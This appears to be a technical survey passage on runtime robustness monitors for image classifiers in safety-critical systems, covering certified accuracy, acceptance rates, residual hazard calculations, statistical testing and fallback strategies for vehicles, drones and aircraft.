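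Availability, the share of inputs a monitor accepts, can be higher than certified accuracy because the monitor also accepts wrong answers that are stable. In De Palma's CIFAR-10 example, the certified accuracy is 64.4% and the network misclassifies 18.4% of the images. Availability is therefore between 64.4% and 82.8%, depending on how many wrong answers the monitor certifies.

MNIST is the easiest case. The 2025 digit classifier of Tobler and colleagues, described earlier, had a certified share of 95.74% at an L2 tolerance of 0.3. The next table gives De Palma's 2026 results on harder tasks, all in the L-infinity norm and averaged over six training runs. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 contain 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 and 1,000 classes, respectively.

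| Pictures | ε | Correct | Correct under attack | Correct and certified | Good inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 64% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% | 63% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% | 49% |

A live monitor on these networks would accept fewer good inputs than the last column shows, because it would have less time than the verifier, which could spend up to 600 seconds on a picture. De Palma's estimates of the total running time work out to an average of about 1 second per picture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 11 seconds at 2/255 and 28 seconds on TinyImageNet. De Palma acknowledges that such a verifier cannot check individual inputs in real time.

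The published figures also somewhat overstate performance on new data. Researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using test-set results, and De Palma did so too, to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by choosing the settings on a separate part of the training data. Every method then produced worse combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy.

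The monitor may also accept a smaller share of disturbed pictures than of clean test pictures. A disturbance of size d can reduce a picture's true radius by up to d, so even the exact monitor is sure to accept a disturbed picture only if the clean one has a radius of at least ε + d. If disturbances can be as large as ε, the share of clean pictures that are robust at 2ε is the safer forecast of the acceptance rate.

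For a system with a tight deadline, networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit may be more useful than those in the table, because they produce a certificate in a single forward pass. De Palma lists SortNet, a specialised network of this kind, as having the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it certified 40.4% of the pictures and classified 54.8% correctly. At 2/255 its certified accuracy was 56.9%, below De Palma's 64.4%, but De Palma's verifier needed 11 seconds per picture.

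### How acceptance falls as the tolerance grows

The exact monitor accepts every input whose radius is at least the tolerance ε, so the distribution of radii gives the acceptance rate at every tolerance, while a single certified accuracy gives it at only one. Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured this distribution in the L-infinity norm for 12 widely used MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*.

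They ran a complete verifier at several distances at once. If it proves an input robust at 0.02, for example, the check at 0.01 can stop, because the input must also be robust there. Checks that run out of time leave a gap between the largest distance at which the verifier has proved robustness and the smallest at which it has found a counterexample. A pessimistic monitor has to use the lower distance.

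On 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. If the median radius is m and the logarithms have standard deviation s, the exact monitor accepts a share

Φ(ln(m/ε) / s)

with Φ as in randomized smoothing. The formula also shows the effect of a loose bound. If an estimate is always a fraction c of the true radius, a pessimistic monitor at tolerance ε accepts the same inputs as an exact monitor at ε/c. The table applies this to an invented network with m = 0.02, s = 0.5 and c = 0.7.

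| ε | Exact monitor accepts | Pessimistic monitor accepts | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | nearly 100% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 75% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 24% | 26% |
| 0.04 | 8% | 2% | 6% |

A loose bound causes the most false rejections when the tolerance ε is close to the median radius. It causes few when ε is small, because almost every estimate is large enough to pass, and few when ε is large, because the exact monitor also rejects most inputs. An engineer therefore cannot judge a bound by its average tightness alone.

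The formula is only a guide. For most networks that Bosman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples, the robustness radii did not follow a log-normal distribution, and complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The acceptance rate is much easier to estimate for a Lipschitz-bounded network. Its L2 check at ε passes when the margin exceeds √2·L·ε, so engineers can run the test set once, record the margins and calculate the acceptance rate at every tolerance.

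Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the radius distributions for training and test pictures. This supports using test data to forecast how many inputs a monitor will accept, as long as the live inputs resemble the test data. They also found that a picture with a small radius on one network usually had a small radius on the others, although the correlation was weaker for test pictures. A second network trained on the same data would therefore tend to be less robust on the same pictures.

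An overall acceptance rate can hide large differences between classes. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the robustness distributions of MNIST classifiers differed significantly between classes in most cases. If the same were true of a car's classifier, the monitor might accept most pictures of vehicles but reject many pictures of pedestrians. Engineers should measure acceptance separately for each class.

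### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, changing only the seed, and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They did the same for detecting frost in pictures of Mars, a task that might matter on a space mission. For each network, they ran a complete verifier on 100 test pictures, using the L-infinity norm and a limit of five minutes per check.

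| Task | ε | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 82% | 22 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54% | 29 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22% | 21 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77% | 6 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62% | 6 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39% | 12 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.06 points, but their certified shares differed by as much as 83 points. A monitor could therefore have very different acceptance rates on two networks with nearly the same test accuracy.

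The steepness of the curve explains much of this. The average share falls from 82% to 22% when ε rises by a third, from 0.006 to 0.008. If one network's radii were all 15% larger than average, its acceptance at 0.007 would be about 82%, the average at 0.006. If they were 15% smaller, its acceptance would drop to around 20%. Le and Cao deliberately chose tolerances over which the average falls from high to low.

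They conclude that recent improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing, because the gains reported in 11 papers were all smaller than the largest variation they found on either task, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. This conclusion goes too far, because their own networks had ordinary training, while much of the work they criticise trains networks specifically for certification. De Palma repeated such training six times on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and obtained a 95% confidence interval of only ±0.24 points for certified accuracy, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly a quarter of a point. The extreme variation may be specific to ordinary networks at tolerances near their median radius, which is the situation an engineer faces when adding a monitor to an existing network.

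One way to reject fewer good inputs is to train several networks and keep the one with the highest acceptance rate. Le and Cao warn against this because a lucky result may not carry over to new data. They split the 100 pictures into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so the best networks on one half were also the best on the other. On the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 0.31, though chance could explain part of that weak correlation because each half had only 50 pictures. Choosing the best of several networks seems reasonable if engineers then measure its acceptance rate on new data.

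### Lowering the cost

The simplest way to accept more inputs is to reduce ε. Doing so doesn't lower accuracy and can reduce all four causes of rejection, but the monitor no longer covers disturbances between the new tolerance and the old one. Engineers can therefore lower ε only if the original value was larger than the disturbances they expect. Retraining the network for the new tolerance also improves accuracy. De Palma's network for 2/255 has 26 points higher accuracy and 29 points higher certified accuracy than the one for 8/255.

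A tighter bound takes longer to compute but leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged. The bracket shows in advance whether a tighter bound is worth the time. In De Palma's results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.4 points, from 35.1% to 36.4%. Most of the lost answers are therefore truly unstable. For the network trained only on adversarial examples, the possible gain at 2/255 is about 72 points.

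An exact second stage, as in a cascade of checkers, also keeps the accuracy and could remove every false rejection if it always finished. Extending the time limit for each check seems to help little once the limit is long. Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds and found the same best combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy. For one training method, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. But 100 seconds is about 3,000 times the interval between frames from a camera running at 30 frames a second, and these results do not show how many checks would finish in a few milliseconds.

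Training for certifiability can reduce both unstable answers and false rejections, but it costs accuracy. At each training step, interval bounds give the worst scores that the network could produce within ε, and training penalises the network if those scores would lead to a wrong answer. Used alone, this penalty makes the network easy to certify but much less accurate. Recent methods therefore combine it with a penalty at an adversarial example. One of them, called MTL-IBP, uses

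penalty = α × (penalty at the interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (penalty at an adversarial example)

With α = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training, and the network is accurate but hard to certify. With α = 1, training uses only the interval bounds. De Palma used α = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, so the larger tolerance needed far more weight on the bounds.

The penalty also rises steeply with the tolerance. The table compares De Palma's networks trained for certification with networks of the same design trained only on adversarial examples. The certified shares are for the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images.

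| ε | Training | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | adversarial examples only | 88.2% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | for certification | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | adversarial examples only | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | for certification | 55.1% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, giving up 7 points of accuracy turns a monitor that rejects almost everything into one that accepts most good inputs. At 8/255, accuracy falls by 23 points and the certified share is still only about a third. The 8/255 result may be unacceptable for a system that acts on every accepted answer but cannot use its fallback often.

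Kaulen and colleagues argue that these methods shouldn't be judged on a single pair of figures, because each method can trade accuracy for certificates. They searched for the best combinations of the two that each method could reach. At 2/255, MTL-IBP gave the most certificates by a small margin, while SABR, which computes bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example, generally kept the highest accuracy. At 8/255, all the methods gave broadly similar results. Even plain interval training, the oldest of them, produced some of the best combinations, so progress at larger tolerances has been slow.

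In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) trained a network on each input at the radius it could currently certify for that input, instead of using one radius for all inputs. This doubled the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at the same accuracy of 75%. The average radius doesn't determine the acceptance rate, though. If half the inputs have a radius of 2ε and the rest have a radius of zero, the average is ε, but the monitor accepts only half the inputs.

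De Palma's own method uses the adversarially trained network as a teacher. The new network learns to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer while also learning from interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the method raised accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, but it also increased the estimated verification time by about half.

That extra time matters for a monitor. De Palma varied how strongly the new network had to imitate its teacher. The fast checks, based on interval and linear bounds, certified the most pictures at a weaker setting than the complete verifier did. The network with the best published certified accuracy may not be the best one for a live system, so it makes sense to compare training settings using the check and time limit the monitor will actually have.

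## How do monitor errors enter the safety and availability figures?

A robustness monitor affects the whole system's availability and its residual hazard, which is the probability that the network misclassifies an input and the monitor accepts it. False rejections lower availability, and false acceptances can raise residual hazard.

### Availability and residual hazard

Take one input at random from the operational profile. Five rates determine both figures:

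- ρ is the share of inputs that are robust, meaning that their true radius is at least ε.
- φ is the share of robust inputs that the monitor falsely rejects.
- ψ is the share of non-robust inputs that the monitor falsely accepts.
- e₁ is the network's error rate on accepted robust inputs.
- e₂ is the network's error rate on accepted non-robust inputs.

An input is robust and accepted with probability ρ(1 − φ), and non-robust and accepted with probability (1 − ρ)ψ. The sum is the availability:

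availability = ρ(1 − φ) + (1 − ρ)ψ

Multiplying each part by its error rate gives the residual hazard:

residual hazard = ρ(1 − φ)e₁ + (1 − ρ)ψe₂

A sound monitor has ψ = 0, so only the first term of each formula remains. It accepts no input that the exact monitor would reject, so its residual hazard cannot be higher than the exact monitor's. However, every false rejection lowers availability.

Suppose 90% of inputs are robust, and the network misclassifies 0.1% of the robust inputs and 5% of the others. The table shows what happens to 10,000 inputs. The unsound monitor has ψ = 0.1 and no false rejections.

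| Monitor | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Availability | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 59 | 1.00 | 0.0059 |
| Exact | 9,000 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| Pessimistic, φ = 0.2 | 7,200 | at most 9 | 0.72 | at most 0.0009 |
| Unsound, ψ = 0.1 | 9,100 | 14 | 0.91 | 0.0014 |

The unsound monitor accepts 100 inputs that the exact monitor would reject. They make up only 1.1% of its acceptances but raise the residual hazard by more than half. The 5% error rate applies to ordinary inputs. If an attacker had produced those 100 inputs, all the answers could be wrong, which would bring the residual hazard to 0.0109.

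### Errors per input and errors per accepted answer

The pessimistic monitor's residual hazard depends on which 1,800 robust inputs it falsely rejects. If it rejects correctly and incorrectly classified inputs at the same rate, about 7 of the 9 wrong answers remain, and the hazard falls to 0.00072. If it rejects only inputs that the network classified correctly, all 9 remain, and the hazard is 0.0009.

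In that second case, the error rate among accepted inputs is 0.0009 / 0.72 = 0.00125, compared with 0.001 for the exact monitor. Accepted answers are less reliable, even though the system accepts no more wrong answers than before. This is the worst case, but in practice a monitor usually rejects more than its share of misclassified inputs because their radii are smaller.

Research on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer, has separate names for these quantities. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) calls the share of accepted inputs "coverage" and the error rate among them "selective risk". *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) defines "generalized risk" as the probability that an input is both accepted and misclassified, which is the residual hazard. It equals selective risk times coverage, here 0.00125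 × 0.72 = 0.0009. If a monitor starts accepting more inputs and the classifier gets all the additional ones right, selective risk falls but generalized risk stays the same.

The residual hazard is the right measure when each input leads to one decision and the fallback is safe. If the system instead rereads the sensor until the monitor accepts, every decision uses an accepted answer, so the error rate among accepted inputs is more relevant. A pessimistic monitor could make such a system slightly less safe than an exact monitor would.

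### Estimating the rates from tests

Engineers can estimate availability and residual hazard without knowing which inputs are robust. They run the network and the monitor on n labelled inputs drawn from the operational profile, then count how many inputs the monitor accepts and how many of those the network gets wrong.

Suppose n tests find no accepted wrong answers. If the true hazard is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The hazard is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the rule of three. Showing that the hazard is below 0.001 at this confidence takes about 3,000 tests with no accepted wrong answers.

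A system can easily fail such a test even if it meets the target. With a true hazard of 0.0009, the chance of no failures in 3,000 inputs is only about 7%. Engineers therefore have to plan for some failures and use more inputs. Nine failures in 10,000 inputs give an upper bound on the hazard of about 0.0016, and 90 in 100,000 give about 0.0011.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested a monitor that checks whether a car's pedestrian detections stay consistent over time. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary simulated drives, and the paper reports a 95% interval of 0 to 3.6% for the false alarm rate. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% because it is a one-sided bound, whereas the paper's interval is two-sided. In 100 harder drives, the monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 79% to 99% for its true detection rate.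 In both misses, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. A robustness monitor could also accept a stable mistake like this.

Testing cannot establish very small failure probabilities. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) cite aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for critical functions such as flight control. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

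Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and that a statistical tool called gRoMA check whether a network complies. The tool estimates how often random disturbances cause errors around each sampled input, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality is valid for any scores between 0 and 1, but it is very loose for rare failures. With 3,000 perfect scores, it gives an upper bound of 0.022 on the failure probability, while the rule of three for pass-or-fail tests gives 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million samples to reach 0.001. The method also assumes that the network's scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, and it does not cover attackers.

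### What soundness saves

The false-acceptance rate ψ is much harder to estimate than the residual hazard. Showing that ψ is below 0.1% takes 3,000 non-robust inputs without a false acceptance. In the worked example, one input in ten is non-robust, so engineers would need about 30,000 inputs and a complete verifier to identify the non-robust ones. The result would still apply only to inputs like those in the test.

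A sound monitor makes this work unnecessary, because a proof shows that ψ is zero for every input. But the proof does not involve the true labels and cannot bound e₁, so engineers still have to measure how often the network is wrong on accepted inputs.

They may also doubt that the proof applies to the program they are running. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes how to combine such partial confidence with test results using conservative Bayesian inference. An engineer states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable probability distribution that fits them.

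For example, suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a monitor is sound, and it then makes no false acceptances on 3,000 non-robust inputs. The worst assumption for the remaining 10% is that ψ is about 1/3,000, which is large enough to matter but small enough for the tests to miss. The expected value of ψ is then at most about 0.000013. Zhao and colleagues propose the method for the network's own failure probability, but prior confidence that a network is perfect is harder to justify, because people disagree about the labels of some pictures and even the best possible classifier would make some errors. The method also assumes independent tests and an unchanging operational profile.

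### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The formulas so far count every wrong answer equally, but confusing two speed limits is less dangerous than missing a stop sign. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score what happens after each answer. Let S be a score for the safety of what follows and M a score for progress with the system's task. The subscript f means that the system uses the network alone, m that it also uses the monitor, and * that it uses a perfect network. Averaging over the operational profile gives three measures:

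safety gain = average of Sₘ(x) − S_f(x)

residual hazard = average of S\*(x) − Sₘ(x)

availability cost = average of M_f(x) − Mₘ(x)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the average of S\*(x) − S_f(x), which is the hazard of the network without a monitor. A monitor can only change how this total divides between the two.

For a classifier, the simplest scoring sets S to 0 for an accepted wrong answer and 1 otherwise, and M to 0 for a rejected right answer and 1 otherwise. Residual hazard then has the same meaning as in the earlier formula. Safety gain is the share of inputs whose answers are wrong and rejected, and availability cost is the share whose answers are right and rejected. In the worked example, the exact monitor has a safety gain of 0.005 and an availability cost of 0.095, even though it makes no false rejections. If the pessimistic monitor's false rejections all fall on right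 answers, they raise the availability cost to 0.275 and leave the safety gain unchanged.

Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using test images with changed brightness. Both monitors reject images with unusual features. One takes the features from the classifier itself, and the other from an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported figures.

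| Source of features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 38% | 27% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 32% | 33% |

The monitor based on the classifier's features rejected 22.8% of the pictures, but the classifier misclassified these about as often as the ones the monitor accepted. Rejecting the same number at random would have produced the same safety gain. A safety gain therefore means little unless it is compared with the share of inputs that the monitor rejects.

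**Avoiding pedestrians.** The second case is a car with an emergency brake. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, with disturbances such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the picture had too little contrast or detections changed implausibly from one frame to the next.

| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
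|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the hazard with little loss of availability when judged by detection errors, but in the simulation it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. Driving time fell so much because the simulation ends when the car brakes, so a single alarm loses all the remaining frames. Eight accidents are too few to estimate the prevention rate with any precision.

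The third case is a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network labels each pixel in an image with a class such as road, building or tree, and the system proposes circular landing zones that seem free of roads and buildings. The monitor re-examines each zone at higher resolution and rejects any zone where it finds a road or building pixel. If no zone remains, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

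Guerin and colleagues ignored availability here because the only aim was to protect people. They used 420 pictures, most with added disturbances such as fog or blur. When they scored each proposed zone separately, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195. These add up to 1, so the monitor seems to have caught 80.5% of the unsafe zones. They then scored the place where the drone would land, giving 0 to any zone with a forbidden pixel and a higher score to safer ground. The safety gain was then 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

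The difference arises because a wrong rejection can be dangerous. If the monitor rejects the only good zone, the drone may come down on a road. The safety gain can be negative for some pictures.

The per-input formula can include this effect. If a rejection leads to harm with probability h, then

total hazard = residual hazard + (1 − availability) × h

With h = 0.02, the worked example gives 0.0029 for the exact monitor and up to 0.0065 for the pessimistic one, compared with 0.0059 without a monitor. The pessimistic monitor could therefore make the system more dangerous, even though it never falsely accepts an answer. Soundness limits only the hazard from accepted answers, so the safety of the whole system also depends on the fallback.

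Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, later applied the three measures to real driving pictures. Their monitor learns which weather and lighting conditions make an object detector unreliable. When they counted only dangerous misses of a stopped car, it had the lowest availability cost of the five monitors they compared, 0.032, but its safety gain was zero. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same pictures, but when they counted all missed objects, the totals ranged from 0.40 to 0.47.

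### A reliability model with robustness evidence

An ordinary test checks the network only at the test inputs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, also use evidence about the inputs around them. They divide the input space into small cells. For each cell i, Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls into it, and λᵢ is the share of the cell that the network misclassifies. The probability of misclassifying a random input is then

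λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

In the worked example, the hazard without a monitor is calculated the same way, but with two groups of inputs instead of cells: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the model on points in a square, each with one of two labels:

1. They find that points with different labels lie at least about 0.004 apart, and divide the square into 62,500 cells of that width. Each cell should then contain only one true label.
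2. They fit a smooth density to the data to estimate Opᵢ.
3. They give each cell the label of the data points inside it. An empty cell gets the label that the network gives to most random points in it. A cell with conflicting labels counts as entirely misclassified.
4. They run the network on random points in each cell to estimate λᵢ.
5. They add up the products and use the variance of the estimates to calculate an upper confidence bound.

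The result is λ = 0.0049, with a reported 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. That bound matches the paper's formula only if the figure listed as the variance is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088.

The estimate also looks too low. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, and if those points follow the operational profile, 1.8% is a direct estimate of the same probability. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness, but the treatment of empty cells may also contribute. If the network gives one wrong label throughout an empty cell, that label wins the vote and is treated as true, so λᵢ is zero. The model can therefore miss stable mistakes, the errors e₁ is meant to capture.

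Images have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the density in that compressed space, and test a sample of balls around pictures. For MNIST, the balls have an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The previous experiments with altered digits showed that a change of that size can give a picture a new true label, so the assumption of one label per ball does not strictly hold.

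Under the model, a more accurate network can also score better than a more robust one. Training on adversarial examples lowered the estimated λ for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

Verified radii could in principle replace the random samples. Dong and colleagues suggest combining λᵢ with formal proofs that cover part of a cell. A cautious estimate would count everything outside the proved region as misclassified. In two dimensions, a verified square with 90% of the cell's width covers 81% of the cell. With 784 pixels, a verified region with the same relative width covers about 10⁻³⁶ of the cell, so the estimate of λᵢ would be almost 1. For images, a verified radius therefore gives almost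 no information about λᵢ unless it covers the whole cell.

The model describes a network without a monitor, so to obtain the residual hazard, engineers would have to count only the points in each cell that the network misclassifies and the monitor accepts. Dong and colleagues connect the component's failure probability to the whole system with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident. In their underwater example, a misclassified object can lead a vehicle too close to a pipeline or cable.

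### A two-level guarantee for a monitored network

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network can be reliable enough on its own and propose a statistical guarantee for the network and its monitor together. Their monitor records features from inside the network, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. It accepts an input if its features fall into a box built from past correct answers and rejects it if they fall into a box built from past errors.

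The first level of the guarantee limits the error rate inside each box b:

P(error rate in b ≤ ε_b) > 1 − δ_b

The second level concerns how many future inputs the monitor can confidently classify. It limits the probability that the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs in one of the confirmed boxes:

P(monitor's error rate ≤ ε_M) > 1 − δ_M

In the worked example's terms, the first level concerns the error rate among accepted inputs, and the second concerns availability. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two for future work. One simple way is to multiply them. If every accepting box has an error rate of at most 0.001 and these boxes receive 80% of inputs, the residual hazard is at most 0.0008.

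Guaranteeing an error limit for each box separately takes many tests. With 100 boxes and 95% confidence that all the limits hold, each limit can have only a 0.05% chance of being invalid. An error limit of 0.001 then takes about 7,600 tests per box without a failure, or 760,000 in total. Setting the same limit on the overall error rate, with 95% confidence, takes only 3,000 tests of accepted inputs, but that average could hide a box with a high error rate. The tests for each box need new data, because a box drawn around correct answers contains no errors among the inputs that defined it.

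The same two levels would work for a robustness monitor if the boxes were replaced with the condition that the certified radius is at least ε. Engineers would measure e₁ on accepted inputs for the first level and the acceptance rate for the second.

Bensalem and colleagues also warn about combining this guarantee with the failure rates of other components. An overall error rate is enough if the failures are unrelated. If fog can disable the camera and the laser scanner at once, multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail, and the analysis needs an error estimate for each input.

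### From monitor accuracy to system figures

Later work uses Markov chains to calculate figures for the whole system from a network's measured errors. A Markov chain is a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022) combine neural network verification with Markov chains to design controllers that meet safety requirements.

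*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a monitor checks for patterns of neuron activity that tend to accompany errors. The paper's tables allow a full count for the heading, which is divided into three classes.

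| Pictures | Number | Wrong heading | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,108 | 3,333 | 30.0% |
| Accepted | 9,125 | 2,190 | 24.0% |
| Rejected | 1,983 | 1,143 | 57.6% |

This monitor does much better than chance, because the network was wrong about the rejected pictures almost twice as often as average. Availability is 82.1% and the residual hazard is 19.7%. Păsăreanu and colleagues put the acceptance rate and the error rates among accepted pictures into a Markov chain, since the system reads the camera again after a rejection. A program calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway and the probability that it turns too far, and both were lower with the monitor.

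They also calculate confidence intervals, but leave out any type of error that never occurred in the data. For example, in 1,991 accepted pictures of an aircraft turned one way, the network never reported that it was turned the other way. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.15%. In their model, this error can break the heading limit in a single step, so leaving it out makes the result too optimistic. The effect is probably small here, because the model includes the opposite mistake, which occurred in 4.8% of accepted pictures of an aircraft turned the other way.

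*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) objects that methods of this type often lack guarantees that account for limited test data.

Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a local robustness check could serve as the monitor, but they could not use a standard one, partly because their network produces numbers instead of labels and they had no access to its training data. Their study is still a good template for a pessimistic monitor. Engineers would replace the pass rate with the share of inputs certified at ε, and measure the network's errors on those inputs. The verified radii would determine which inputs pass, but the error rates would still have to come from labelled data.

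Salvi and colleagues use a simpler calculation. They estimate that their detector misses a relevant object in 23.2% of frames and that a stopped car appears ahead in 0.22% of frames. Multiplying these and treating every such miss as a crash gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames a second. The rate is this high because a crash in their scenario takes 14 missed frames in a row, which a per-frame rate doesn't account for.

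### When the inputs change

All these estimates assume that live inputs resemble the test inputs. A change in the inputs can affect the worked example in two very different ways.

| Change | Hazard without a monitor | Hazard with the exact monitor | Availability with the exact monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0059 | 0.0009 | 0.90 |
| Robust share falls from 0.9 to 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.0007 | 0.70 |
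| Error rate on robust inputs rises from 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0140 | 0.0090 | 0.90 |

If more inputs are non-robust, the monitor rejects them, so the hazard stays low and engineers can see that availability has dropped. If the network makes more stable mistakes, the hazard rises tenfold while the acceptance rate stays the same. Only labelled live data or an independent check, such as a second sensor, would reveal the problem.

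*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) accounts for the change in distribution in a formal bound. Its monitor uses past data to set an alarm threshold. The probability of a missed alarm is at most the sum of a chosen level, a small term that shrinks as the data grow, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With a chosen level of 0.01, a small term of 0.001 and a distance of 0.05, the change in distribution raises the bound from 0.011 to 0.061.

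The same reasoning applies to a measured residual hazard. If tests establish a hazard of 0.0009 and the distance is 0.05, the live hazard could be as high as 0.0509. A modest change can therefore make a precise test result almost useless as a guarantee, and engineers rarely know the distance. The measures of Guerin and colleagues and the guarantee of Bensalem and colleagues have the same weakness because both are averages over a fixed distribution.

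Dong and colleagues' model can adapt to some changes. If fog becomes more common, engineers can raise the weights Opᵢ of the foggy cells and keep the existing estimates of λᵢ. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the weights from live data, which doesn't need to be labelled, and adding a detector for sudden changes. New weights don't help with inputs unlike any the engineers have tested.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate error model for each type of environment. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) measures the network's errors again as conditions change and computes a new controller. Both methods need enough labelled data for the new conditions.

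An attacker causes a more serious problem, because measured error rates describe inputs that arrive by chance. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) argues that existing guarantees assume a monitor's errors are either absent or random, and that an attack on its inputs can make it fail abruptly instead of at a steady rate. If a monitor falsely accepts 10% of non-robust inputs, an attacker can search for those inputs and send only them, which could raise the attacker's success rate to nearly 100%. A sound monitor makes no false acceptances, but the attacker can still search for stable mistakes, and a low measured e₁ does not limit how often that search succeeds.

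## What do rejections do to a system in operation?

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so even a monitor that rarely rejects a frame by mistake will do so many times a day. The effect of a rejection depends on what the system does next. One rejected frame may delay the system by a tenth of a second, while several in a row may stop a car in traffic.

### Fallbacks

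The simplest fallback after a rejection is to read the sensor again. Until it accepts a new answer, the system keeps acting on the last accepted one. This is safe only for a short time because the old answer soon goes out of date. At 50 km/h, for example, a car moves 1.4 metres between frames.

A second sensor can take over for longer. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tests this on a simulated aircraft that steers by camera. When a detector flags a failure, the aircraft steers by GPS instead. Another version slows the aircraft a little at each failure, until the camera delivers a safe image or the aircraft stops. A slower aircraft covers less ground per frame and needs less distance to brake. The safety mechanism reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 cycles a second.

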